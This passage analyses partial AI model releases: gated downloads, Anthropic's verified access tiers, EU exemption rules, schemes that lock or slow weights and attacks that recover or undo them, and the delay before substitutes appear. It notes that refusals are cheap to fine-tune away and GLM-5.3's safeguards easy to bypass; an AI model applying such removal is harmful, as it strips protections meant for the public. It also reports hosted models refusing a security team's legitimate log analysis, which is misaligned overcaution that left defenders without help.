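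Kyutai now relies on each user's promise to get consent instead of limiting everyone to prepared voices. Its documentation describes a command that turns a recording into a small reusable voice file, a step Kyutai had withheld six months earlier.

The hardware requirements add no friction either. Pocket TTS has only 100 million parameters, a small fraction of the 2025 model's total. It uses two cores of an ordinary processor and generates speech about six times faster than real time on a MacBook Air.

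Kyutai's list of projects built on the model suggests how hard the consent rule is to apply. One project lets players talk to characters in the game *Hogwarts Legacy* "with their original voice". Those voices belong to actors, and the list includes no information on whether they agreed. Kyutai may know more about the project than its one-line description includes. Still, a developer enforcing the rule strictly would have to ask about consent before listing such a project.

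By June 2026, an ungated copy of Pocket TTS was online. The model's licence permitted this redistribution.

The gate determines who can get the files from Kyutai, but a permissive licence lets those recipients pass them on. One person can accept the conditions, download the model and lawfully publish it where others can get it without accepting the conditions. People who use that copy never give Kyutai their contact details and may never see the list of prohibited uses. In the calculation above, *p* therefore becomes the chance that somebody chooses to republish the model, rather than the chance that somebody breaks the rules.

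This makes the copy easy to find and keep online. Meta hadn't given LLaMA's recipients permission to republish the weights, so it could ask a website to remove them, and a cautious company had good reason not to use the weights. Kyutai has no such grounds for removing a copy that complies with its licence. It could try to enforce the ban on impersonation against a person who misuses the model, but someone who never accepted the conditions might argue that they never agreed to it.

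A developer that wants its gate to last would have to forbid redistribution, which many open-source users would dislike. The ban would give the developer a way to keep leaked copies off reputable sites, where most opportunistic users would look. It wouldn't stop the leak itself, as LLaMA's first week shows.

Kyutai's gate has some value because it shows the rules to people who visit the official page, some of whom may not have realised that cloning a stranger's voice could get them into trouble. But it mostly warns people rather than stopping them, and it is considerably weaker than the omission it replaced.

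### Applying for Claude Mythos 5.2

Users of a hosted model cannot leak its files, because they never have them. The developer can also demand and control much more, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need the model's abilities in those fields for beneficial work can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) points out the difficulty that finding a security flaw to fix it takes the same skills as finding one to exploit.

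Access widened gradually. By 2 June 2026 Anthropic was raising the number of organisations with access to an earlier Mythos model from roughly 50 to 200, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). In October the company merged its access schemes for security work into one programme with three tiers, and independent researchers can now apply for the lowest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the requirements:

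| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Finding and confirming flaws, analysing malicious software, responding to attacks | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and building the tools for this | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None; reviewed with the US government |

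An individual must show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. Evidence for the higher tiers must come from a source Anthropic can check independently, such as a public register. For example, a small testing firm might need a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. This standard is much higher than Genpio's.

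Checks continue after approval. By default, Anthropic keeps users' data for 30 days to look for misuse, though some customers are exempt. An organisation that exceeds its limit on users in the two higher tiers loses access through Anthropic's developer platform until it is back under the limit. Members can use the model on their own organisation's systems, but they need separate approval to do security work for customers, and those customers can't send requests to the model themselves. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

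A hosted gate can fail if approved users share or resell their accounts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models. Anthropic's rules make shared or resold access harder to sustain. Defense users have to replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys from them.

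Withdrawal works on a hosted model, as events in June 2026 showed. According to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026), the Trump administration ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off access to Mythos 5 because of national security risks, and the company complied. About two weeks later, the government partly reversed the order and restored access for more than 100 trusted American organisations. Anthropic also suspended and later restored Fable 5. Mythos users had no copies to fall back on, whereas people kept using their copies of VibeVoice after Microsoft withdrew its code.

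That control has a downside for legitimate users. Defenders lost a tool in the middle of their work because of a dispute they weren't part of, which wouldn't have happened with a model on their own machines. Defenders have also come to rely heavily on these models. A subset of the organisations in the earlier programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). One analyst at the consultancy Booz Allen used Mythos to review eight production systems in 12 days, a job the firm says would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

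Identity checks also create a privacy risk, because somebody has to handle the documents. In June 2026 Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it ask some users for a scan of their identity document, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) explains that this was for users appealing after the company had flagged their accounts. An outside firm, Persona, carries out the checks, and users have criticised how long it keeps data. A one-click gate avoids this problem because it collects almost nothing.

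### The EU's open-source exemption

Gates can also add to a provider's legal duties in the European Union. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but some providers of open-source models are exempt from some of them.

To earn the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also make three things public:

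- the model's parameters, including its weights
- information about its architecture
- information about how to use it, including its abilities and limitations.

A provider that qualifies doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it doesn't have to appoint a representative there either. It must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data.

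The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret "access" as anyone's right to obtain the model without payment or other restrictions, except for reasonable safety and security measures such as user verification. A developer can therefore check who is downloading its model and keep the exemption, provided that the checks don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. The guidelines also allow proportionate licence terms against uses that would seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights. Kyutai's ban on impersonation appears to be such a term.

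A model also fails to qualify for the exemption if its licence restricts it to research or bans users from passing it on, so LLaMA's original research-only terms would have failed. Under the guidelines, charging for access counts against the provider too. So does collecting personal data, unless the provider uses the data strictly for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A company that added contact details from its request form to a marketing list could lose the exemption.

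Under these conditions, users must have an unrestricted right to redistribute the model or any modified version, according to the legal commentary site LexBlog. The provider may verify the first person who downloads the weights, but must let that person pass them to anyone without further checks. A gate that satisfies the guidelines therefore doesn't prevent what happened to Pocket TTS. The provider can instead forbid redistribution and accept the extra paperwork, which would be a negligible burden for a large company but might be a noticeable one for a small laboratory.

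Leaving out part of a model may also disqualify a developer from the exemption. If some of the weights are missing, the developer will have trouble arguing that it has made the parameters public. This probably doesn't matter for small speech models, because the guidelines' indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10²³ computing operations in training, and Pocket TTS is almost certainly far below it.

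The exemption also doesn't cover models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models have the full set of duties even if the licence is open, so the developers with the strongest safety reasons to restrict downloads have no exemption to lose by doing so.

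## Weights published in a locked or slowed form

Access controls can't restrain people who already have a copy of the model, so several research groups have tried to build restrictions into the weights. The developer publishes a model that anyone can run, but hides or alters its parameters so that it runs slowly, resists fine-tuning or keeps some abilities locked. The groups have mostly tested these ideas on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

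Most of the designs are meant at least partly to stop competitors from building products on the developer's expensive weights without paying. That is easier than preventing misuse. A competitor is usually a company the developer can sue, and it will buy a licence if breaking the protection costs more. A misuser may not care about owning or modifying the weights as long as the model produces the text they want.

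### TaylorMLP

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes publishing a language model in a form that gives its usual answers several times more slowly. People could try it on private data without sending that data to the developer, and those who wanted full speed would apply for the ordinary weights.

Each layer of a language model has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The method, TaylorMLP, alters only the MLPs. An MLP multiplies its input by a first table of weights, which gives a list of numbers. It adds a constant *b* to each number *z*, passes the result through a fixed curve *f* called the activation function, and multiplies by a second table of weights. A single weight *w* in the second table therefore contributes this much to the output:

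*w* · *f*(*z* + *b*)

TaylorMLP leaves the first table public and hides *w* and *b* with a Taylor series, which approximates a smooth curve near a chosen point by a sum of powers. The developer chooses a reference value *z*₀ in the middle of the range that *z* covers on a large sample of text, and cuts the series off after the *N*th power:

*f*(*z* + *b*) ≈ *f*(*z*₀ + *b*) + *f*′(*z*₀ + *b*)(*z* − *z*₀) + … + *f*⁽ᴺ⁾(*z*₀ + *b*)(*z* − *z*₀)ᴺ / *N*!

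Here *f*⁽ᴺ⁾ is the *N*th derivative of the curve, and *N*! is 1 × 2 × … × *N*. The developer multiplies each coefficient by *w* in advance and publishes only the products, along with *z*₀:

θₙ = *w* · *f*⁽ⁿ⁾(*z*₀ + *b*) / *n*!

The user's computer then computes θ₀ + θ₁(*z* − *z*₀) + θ₂(*z* − *z*₀)² and so on, without using *w* or *b* directly.

For example, suppose *w* = 2, *b* = −0.4 and *z*₀ = 0.4, and *f* is SiLU, the curve used in Llama models, where *f*(*x*) = *x* / (1 + e⁻ˣ). For *N* = 8, the developer publishes nine numbers: 0, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.0417, 0, 0.0042, 0 and −0.0004. If a user's text produces *z* = 1.4, then *z* − *z*₀ = 1, and the user only has to add the numbers. The original MLP would have given 2 × *f*(1) = 1.4621. The table shows the result for different values of *N*, next to measurements by Wang, Chuang and colleagues on Llama-3-8B.

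| Highest power *N* | Result in the example | Llama-3-8B: time per token | Llama-3-8B: average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | 1.4621 | 1× | 0.440 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2× | 0.207 |
| 2 | 1.5000 | 2.2× | 0.434 |
| 4 | 1.4583 | 4.3× | 0.440 |
| 6 | 1.4625 | 7.4× | 0.441 |
| 8 | 1.4621 | 10.5× | 0.441 |

Each extra term slows output because it requires another multiplication by a table as large as the one being replaced. Llama-3-8B regained its full accuracy at *N* = 4. Mistral-7B and Phi-2 needed *N* = 8, which made them 8.7 and 3.9 times slower, respectively.

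With SiLU, the series converges only within a limited distance of *z*₀, about 3.14 in the example, despite the paper's argument that it converges for any input. An input 4 away from *z*₀ would give −9.2 at *N* = 8, when the right answer is 7.9. Wang, Chuang and colleagues avoid this problem by converting only the parts of the second table whose inputs vary least. In Llama-3-8B, they converted 10,000 of the 14,336 columns in each of 32 layers, or 1.31 billion weights.

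They also tested whether someone could replace the hidden weights by distillation. They reset those weights in Llama-3-8B to random values and trained them to reproduce the original model's output. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 12.72 for the original model and 12.75 for the protected one. For the distilled copy, the paper gives 256.62 in a table and 265.62 in the text, presumably a swap of two digits. The copy was useless at either figure, and in one example it repeated a single meaningless word. But the training consisted of one pass through 35,600 text samples, which is very little for 1.31 billion weights, so the result is little evidence that distillation would also fail with far more data and compute.

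Some of this protection would carry over to misuse. A spammer who needs millions of messages would have to pay for several times as much computing. Someone who wants a single set of dangerous instructions would hardly notice the delay, and the protected model would be just as likely to write them. Users could also halve the delay by using *N* = 2, which reduces Llama-3-8B's accuracy only a little. And people who get the ordinary weights from the developer can leak them, as happened with LLaMA.

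### What a security proof would have to say

In *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (June 2025), Yang, Tang and colleagues found that TaylorMLP was insecure. They recovered nearly all the hidden weights of each model they tested for less than a dollar of computing.

The designers had called such recovery infeasible without defining what an attacker could do. According to Yang and colleagues, a proper proof needs an exact description of the scheme, a precise security goal and an explicit assumption that some mathematical problem is hard to solve. It then has to show that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve that problem. They define three possible goals, each as a game that an attacker should lose:

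- **Weight recovery:** the attacker gets the published model and tries to reproduce the original weights to within a set tolerance.
- **Efficient inference:** the attacker gets the published model and an input, and tries to produce the same output with less computing than the published model needs.
- **Indistinguishability:** the attacker gets two original models trained on the same data and the published form of one of them, and tries to tell which one it came from.

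A scheme meets a goal if no attacker within the stated computing limits has more than a negligible chance of winning. In the third game, the standard is instead that no such attacker does noticeably better than guessing. Preventing weight recovery is the weakest goal. Anyone who recovers the weights can run them at full speed, so a scheme that prevents efficient inference must also prevent recovery.

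None of these three goals refers to harm, so a slowed model could meet them all and still write phishing emails for anyone who asked. A goal aimed at misuse would have to specify the harmful task, how well the attacker must be able to do it, and the smallest budget needed to reach that level. The developer also needs the proof before release, because it can't switch copies people have already downloaded to a better scheme.

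### Making fine-tuning expensive

Other researchers have tried to make fine-tuning open weights require a lot of compute, which bears more directly on misuse because fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rescales some of the weights so that the model's output stays the same but training can progress only in tiny steps. Applying the method to ten layers of OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model takes under 15 seconds.

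Rosati and colleagues also proved a limit on their own method and a broad class of similar ones. An attacker who knows enough about the method can restore fast training, and the only drawback is that the model grows in proportion to the amount of slowing undone. They therefore distinguish preventing accidental misuse, for which slowing is still worthwhile, from stopping motivated attackers. This resembles the distinction between opportunistic and determined users, except that an opportunistic user may well mean harm.

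Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, build resistance to fine-tuning into the model during its main training. They train only 70% of the parameters, leave the rest at their random starting values and keep secret which ones were trained. Someone who fine-tunes the model without this information disturbs both the trained and untrained parameters, which makes training less stable. The researchers' reasons include lost revenue as well as harmful fine-tuning.

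The protection had a modest effect. After ordinary fine-tuning, a protected model with about 1.1 billion parameters classified the sentiment of 76% of sentences correctly, compared with 83% for an unprotected one. Both had started at about 51%, roughly what guessing would achieve, so an attacker would still have got most of the benefit of fine-tuning. Because the starting scores were so low, the tests can't show whether the protection damaged the model.

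#### Apple's lock

In May 2026, researchers at Apple published a lock that relies on a difference between running a model and training it. A computer running a model can discard each intermediate result once the next layer has used it. During training, it also has to work backwards through the layers to adjust the weights, so it must store those results or recalculate them.

*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) replaces each MLP with a chain of about 140 very thin layers. The chain has about as many parameters as the MLP and computes nearly the same function, but fine-tuning has to handle the intermediate results of every thin layer. Fine-tuning settings that suit the original model also tend to work badly on the locked one.

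The developer first trains each chain to copy the MLP it replaces, then trains all the chains together until the whole model's output matches the original's. For Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, this took about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a sixth of the compute for training a model of that size from scratch, by a common rule of thumb.

The model also loses some quality. The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the minimum increase in computing needed to fine-tune the model to the same standard on Wikipedia text.

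| Model | MMLU before locking | MMLU after locking | Increase in fine-tuning cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 40.3% | 36.8% | At least 6.4× |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55.4% | 48.5% | At least 13.3× |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.0% | 58.1% | Not measured |

A developer would be reluctant to give up 15 points on its best model. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that the loss would shrink with more training and with access to the model's original training text, which they didn't have for Qwen3. They also trained three models of their own and locked them using the same text, and most scores fell by less than 1.5 points. But those models did no better than chance on MMLU before locking, so the result can't show whether locking would damage a stronger model's knowledge.

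Locking also slows the model. With custom software, the locked 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 takes about 1.2 times as long as the original to process a 32,000-token prompt, and about 3.5 times as long to process a 1,000-token prompt.

Fine-tuning the smallest Qwen3 model takes 109 times as long when it is locked, a much larger penalty than the one in the table. Sakamoto and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because it includes inefficiencies that better software would remove. With standard software optimisation for both the locked and unlocked models, each training step takes about five times as long on the locked model, instead of 24 times. That would cut the total time penalty to roughly 25 times.

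The researchers also fine-tuned their own locked and unlocked models on a collection of unsafe answers. At the smallest size, the unlocked models needed 3.2 times less training text to match the locked models' best results, but at 8 billion parameters they needed only 1.9 times less. The test measured how well the models predicted unsafe answers, not whether they gave more harmful answers afterwards. Removing refusals costs so little money that people may be able to afford even a large multiple of it.

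#### The cost of undoing the lock

An attacker could instead undo the lock once and then fine-tune the restored model as often as they liked, using little compute each time. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that undoing the lock takes about 50 times as much compute as a single fine-tuning run, or slightly more than locking the model took. The estimate comes only from the 0.6-billion-parameter model. It is a lower bound, because the restored model was still improving when they stopped training it, and attackers without the text used for locking would make slower progress.

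Fifty times the length of the fine-tuning run is only about 15 hours on one data-centre chip, because the run took 18 minutes (5,000 steps of about 0.22 seconds each). Renting the chip for 15 hours would probably cost less than $100. Restoring a large model would cost far more, but only one person has to do it.

The estimate assumes the attacker has the published weights and knows how the lock works, but doesn't have the developer's private information. It also assumes the attacker's budget is far below the cost of training a comparable model, either from scratch or by distillation. Making the method public is sensible, because a lock that relies on a secret method would fail as soon as someone worked the method out.

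### Locking an ability with a secret key

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to keep sensitive abilities from the public while letting approved users run them locally. The published model works normally, but a secret key lists how to rearrange about 5% of its weights to make it more capable. The developer has to train the model from the start to work in both arrangements. It then teaches the restricted material to the rearranged version and penalises any change in how the public version behaves. This adds about 5% to the computing needed for the main training.

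In one test, they taught a 180-million-parameter model 400 invented biographies. The model recalled all of them with the key and none without it. Fine-tuning the public version on half the biographies didn't recover any of the others, whereas a little training on other pictures had restored much of Chameleon's disabled image output. Having 85% of the key was almost as useless as having 5%.

But invented biographies are easy to keep secret because nobody can learn them from another source, whereas much dangerous knowledge is available in textbooks and papers. The public version memorised the biographies it was given as quickly as an ordinary model, so the lock wouldn't slow down an attacker who trained it on their own material. Filtering the training data has the same limitation.

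Unlike filtering, locking can fail completely if the key leaks. The key for El Feghali and colleagues' 650-million-parameter model takes up about 13 kilobytes, and they estimate about 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters, so an approved user could email it to anyone. They tested only two small models, with 180 and 650 million parameters, and offer no cryptographic proof. They also found that training leaves traces in the weights that partly show which ones the key moves, and these traces might help a stronger attack.

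### The limit on hiding parameters

Someone who can run a model can give it as much text as they like, record the output and train another model to imitate it, without learning the hidden parameters. An attacker with enough computing power could distil a slowed model into a fast one this way, so Yang and colleagues had to limit the attacker's computing power in their efficient-inference goal. Sakamoto and colleagues estimate that distilling a comparable model costs about the same order as training one from scratch, and accept that no lock can withstand an attacker who can afford either.

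Hiding the parameters of a runnable model can make its behaviour more expensive to copy, but cannot prevent copying. Almost no misuser could afford to copy all the behaviour of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, though someone who wants only one of its abilities could probably copy that ability for much less.

If an ability needs a secret key, people without the key can't run it, so they have no behaviour to copy. But the key is then a part the developer has left out of the release, and anyone who obtains it, at only a few kilobytes, has the whole ability.

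## How long the delay lasts and whom it delays

In the best-known cases, the delay from withholding part of a model has ranged from none to about six months. The table lists 12 of these cases, roughly from the shortest delay to the longest. "Leak" includes copies that the licence allowed people to pass on.

| Release | Withheld part | Time until available elsewhere | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice (2025) | Code, withdrawn after 11 days | None: copies already existed | Leak |
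| Voxtral TTS (2026) | Voice encoder | None: another open model already cloned voices. Two months for a slow workaround | Substitute, then rebuild |
| LLaMA (2023) | Weights, behind a request form | 7 days | Leak |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Base checkpoint | About 9 days, for an imitation | Rebuild |
| Stable Diffusion (2022) | Weights, during a hosted stage | 12 days | Leak |
| Chameleon (2024) | Image output | Under 3 weeks | Rebuild |
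| MegaTTS 3 (2025) | Voice encoder | About 4 months | Rebuild |
| Pocket TTS (2026) | Nothing, but the download had a gate | 5 months at most | Leak |
| GPT-2 (2019) | Largest weights | About 6 months | Rebuild |
| Kyutai TTS (2025) | Voice network | About 6 months | Substitute |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Code and weights | About 6 months | Rebuild |
| DALL-E (2021) | Main network | 6 months for a crude imitation, 19 for a better model | Rebuild, then substitute |

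The delay depended mostly on how much work outsiders had to do. It lasted days when somebody had the files and was willing to share them. It lasted up to three weeks when the published weights still contained most of the missing ability, as with Chameleon and gpt-oss. It lasted about six months when outsiders had to train a large network themselves.

### Successes that leave no record

A list like this makes withholding look less effective than it is. People who restore a missing part usually publish a paper or a download, which journalists may cover, but people who look for an encoder, fail to find one and give up don't announce it.

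Suppose ten developers each withhold one part of a model they release. Outsiders restore four of the parts after an average of five months, and the other six are still missing after two years. Anyone who looked only at the four restored parts would conclude that withholding a part delays outsiders by five months on average, even though most of the delays have already lasted two years.

A withheld part that stays missing is good evidence of friction only if people tried to get it. In some cases nobody may have wanted it, so its absence wouldn't count as a success.

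The table probably understates how long a typical omission lasts for the public and overstates how long the listed omissions delayed the most capable users. Its dates show when a part became public, but a determined user may have had it earlier, as the groups that privately replicated GPT-2 did.

### Why the fastest route sets the delay

If the withheld part took exactly 24 months to leak and 6 months to rebuild, and a substitute took exactly 8 months to appear, the delay would be 6 months, and making leaks rarer would not lengthen it.

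Real waiting times are uncertain, and this makes the expected delay shorter still. Suppose the same figures are averages of independent, exponential waiting times, the kind with a constant chance of success that Commey assumes. A route with an average wait of 24 months then has a rate of 1/24 per month, and the rates add:

1/24 + 1/6 + 1/8 = 8/24 = 1/3 per month

The expected delay is therefore three months, half the average for the fastest route alone, because the delay ends when any route succeeds and a slower route sometimes succeeds first. The rebuild comes first half the time, the substitute three times in eight, and the leak one time in eight. The chance that the part is still unavailable after six months is about 14%.

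If the developer doubles the average time needed to rebuild the part to 12 months, the sum becomes 1/24 + 1/12 + 1/8 = 1/4, and the expected delay rises only from three months to four. Even if rebuilding became impossible, the delay would rise only to six months, because people could still wait for a leak or a substitute. Preventing all leaks would add less than two weeks to the original three months.

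The three-month estimate assumes that the three waiting times are independent, but a detailed technical paper or better coding agents can speed up both a rebuild and a substitute. If the three times always rose and fell in proportion, the rebuild would always come first and the expected delay would be six months. The actual expected delay is probably between the two.

Commey notes that when a user needs several missing parts, the slowest one sets the delay if people can work on them at the same time, but the times add up if people have to restore them in sequence. This favours withholding several parts together, unless a single leak contains them all.

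### Delay per actor

The same omission can delay one group by a week and another by years. *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the paper whose treatment of removable safeguards came up earlier, builds its model of release policy around this difference. Commey considers three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic misusers, and the many separate defenders who protect computer systems. The developer chooses among four policies:

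- keeping the model under controlled access
- giving it to selected defenders first and publishing the weights later
- publishing the weights at once with default safeguards
- publishing them at once with hardly any.

How long each group is delayed depends mainly on the rate at which it finds an adequate substitute while the developer restricts the model. If this rate is *a* per year for sophisticated adversaries and *d* per year for defenders, their average waits are 1/*a* and 1/*d* years. The probability of having found a substitute after *t* years is 1 − e⁻ᵃᵗ for an adversary and 1 − e⁻ᵈᵗ for a defender.

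Releasing the model helps only those who would still have been waiting. If it is *k* times as useful to an adversary as to a defender, release adds *k*e⁻ᵃᵗ to what the adversary can be expected to do at time *t*, and e⁻ᵈᵗ to what the defender can. Defenders therefore gain more when

*k* < e⁽ᵃ⁻ᵈ⁾ᵗ

If the model is equally useful to defenders and adversaries (*k* = 1), release helps defenders more whenever adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. That is plausible when the adversary is a state agency, which can steal weights or buy access through intermediaries, and the defender is a volunteer who maintains open-source software and usually can't do either.

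#### A worked case

In one of Commey's numerical cases, adversaries wait an average of six months for a substitute (*a* = 2) and defenders wait two years (*d* = 0.5). After one year of restriction, 86% of adversaries have one, compared with 39% of defenders. If the model were equally useful to both groups, releasing it then would add 0.14 units of capability to adversaries and 0.61 to defenders.

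If the model is instead five times as useful to adversaries, release adds 0.68 to them and still adds 0.61 to defenders. Adversaries then gain slightly more, even though they find substitutes four times as fast. The two gains are equal when this multiple, *k*, is e¹·⁵, or about 4.5.

The result depends as much on the date chosen as on the other numbers. Release favours adversaries one year after the decision but defenders after two years, when nearly all the adversaries would have had a substitute anyway. At that point, release adds only 0.09 to adversaries' expected capability and 0.37 to defenders'.

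The comparison between defenders and sophisticated adversaries also leaves out opportunistic misusers. They rarely look for a substitute, so a release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. A release could therefore help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries and still do more harm than good.

#### Weighing the policies

Commey compares the policies by estimating the harm from each one over time. Harm grows with the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and grows faster as the gap widens. Commey adds the harm from opportunistic misuse, subtracts the total from the model's other benefits, and gives less weight to later years. Commey also subtracts a one-time penalty for open weights, because nobody can recall them.

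With the baseline numbers, giving selected defenders a head start scored best, at −1.07. Open weights with safeguards scored −1.11, controlled access −1.46, and open weights with minimal safeguards −1.96. Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Open weights with safeguards came first in 44% of them, the head start in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open weights with minimal safeguards in 7%.

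The useful result is that no policy is always best. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they aren't probabilities. Controlled access came out best 8% of the time with narrower ranges and 32% with wider ones.

#### When removable safeguards are worthwhile

In the model, sophisticated adversaries can remove any safeguard, but safeguarded weights still usually do better than unsafeguarded ones. In the baseline case, opportunistic misuse of unsafeguarded weights causes 0.62 units of harm a year, and safeguards deter 62% of it, preventing 0.38 units. Safeguards also reduce defenders' benefit of 1.50 by 13%, a loss of about 0.20 if one unit of defence prevents one unit of harm. Other users lose a further 0.06, which leaves a net gain of about 0.13 a year. On these figures, excluding one-time costs, safeguards are worthwhile if they deter more than 41% of opportunistic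 misuse.

This result applies less well to a missing part than to a refusal, because Commey assumes that the safeguards deter the same share of misuse indefinitely. Once somebody publishes a replacement encoder, opportunistic users can download it. If that happens after three months on average, as in the waiting-time example, the total value of deterrence falls to about 8% of what it would have been without a replacement.

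Whether the omission is still worthwhile then depends on what legitimate users do. If they adopt the unofficial replacement too, their losses end when the misusers' delay does, and the omission leaves a small net gain. If careful companies avoid the replacement because of its licence or uncertain origin, they keep losing out after misusers are no longer delayed. With the baseline numbers, the losses would be about eight times the gain. An omission is hard to justify when a replacement is likely to appear soon and legitimate users can't rely on it.

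#### The value of a head start

A head start helps only if defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy at rate *r* and the head start lasts *w* years, the chance of this is

*r* / (*r* + *a*) × (1 − e⁻⁽ʳ⁺ᵃ⁾ʷ)

In Commey's example, defenders need two years on average and adversaries three months. A one-year head start then succeeds only 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would succeed at most one time in nine.

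The baseline is more favorable to defenders, who need 4.8 months on average, while adversaries need 12.6. At these speeds, which are Commey's illustrative values, the two-week pause that Z.ai announced for GLM-5.3 would protect a typical defender about 9% of the time, and a five-month head start would do so about 55% of the time.

#### How far to trust the model

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute and how many attackers only a public release would enable. So the model is better for working out what a developer needs to know than for choosing a policy.

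Some of its simplifications also matter for incomplete releases. It ignores leaks by the selected defenders, which would be an unsafe assumption if they received downloadable weights, since LLaMA's access restrictions lasted a week before its weights leaked. It also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, but the slow workaround for Voxtral was adequate for copying one person's voice and useless for a business. It treats sophisticated and opportunistic adversaries separately, although either group may share what it has restored.

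The balance between attackers and defenders is also specific to cybersecurity, where both sides need to find the same flaws. Cloning its customers' voices would give a bank samples for training a detector, but little other protection. For a voice encoder, *k* is probably large, so release could favour impersonators even if they would soon have found another model.

One incident supports the idea that restrictions can delay the wrong people. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to Commey, its security team asked commercial hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the material contained real attack code. The team finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. Nobody has measured how often this happens, or how long it would have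 taken to arrange an exception.

### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

Cybersecurity offers a recent estimate of how quickly a substitute can appear for a restricted model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself. It gave access only to trusted defenders, through its Project Glasswing programme. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Platformer that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months" (*Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*).

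Z.ai's two-week pause ended in late August, so the public had GLM-5.3's weights less than five months after Anthropic's announcement. On 29 September Anthropic published its own tests of the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the head start Anthropic had given defenders was over, and found GLM-5.3's safeguards easy to bypass.

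*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports two tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. The first asked each model to build a complete attack on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). If the attempts were independent, luck alone could easily account for the difference. On the second test, which had 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, released only in June, scored zero.

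GLM-5.3 was further behind in other tests. Vonk writes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, judged in September that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the best American models on cyber tasks. On the Chrome test, CAISI scored it at 61% and the top American model at 100%.

The two sets of results don't really conflict. CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, while Anthropic counted only complete attacks. CAISI also compared GLM-5.3 with the best American score, whereas Anthropic asked whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with one particular model from April. An open model can catch up with a restricted one while the restricted model's developer moves further ahead.

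A broader measure raises more doubt about whether GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview. *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August, that was January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Epoch's index combines many cyber tests, so GLM-5.3, with its specialised training, may match Mythos Preview at building individual attacks and still be weaker at other things.

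Longer operations are one likely weakness. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was still behind the leading models.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest, as Vonk points out, because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. This is a reason to check Anthropic's results against other people's. Those results also show that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model for cyber tasks at the time, but they differ on how complete a substitute it was.

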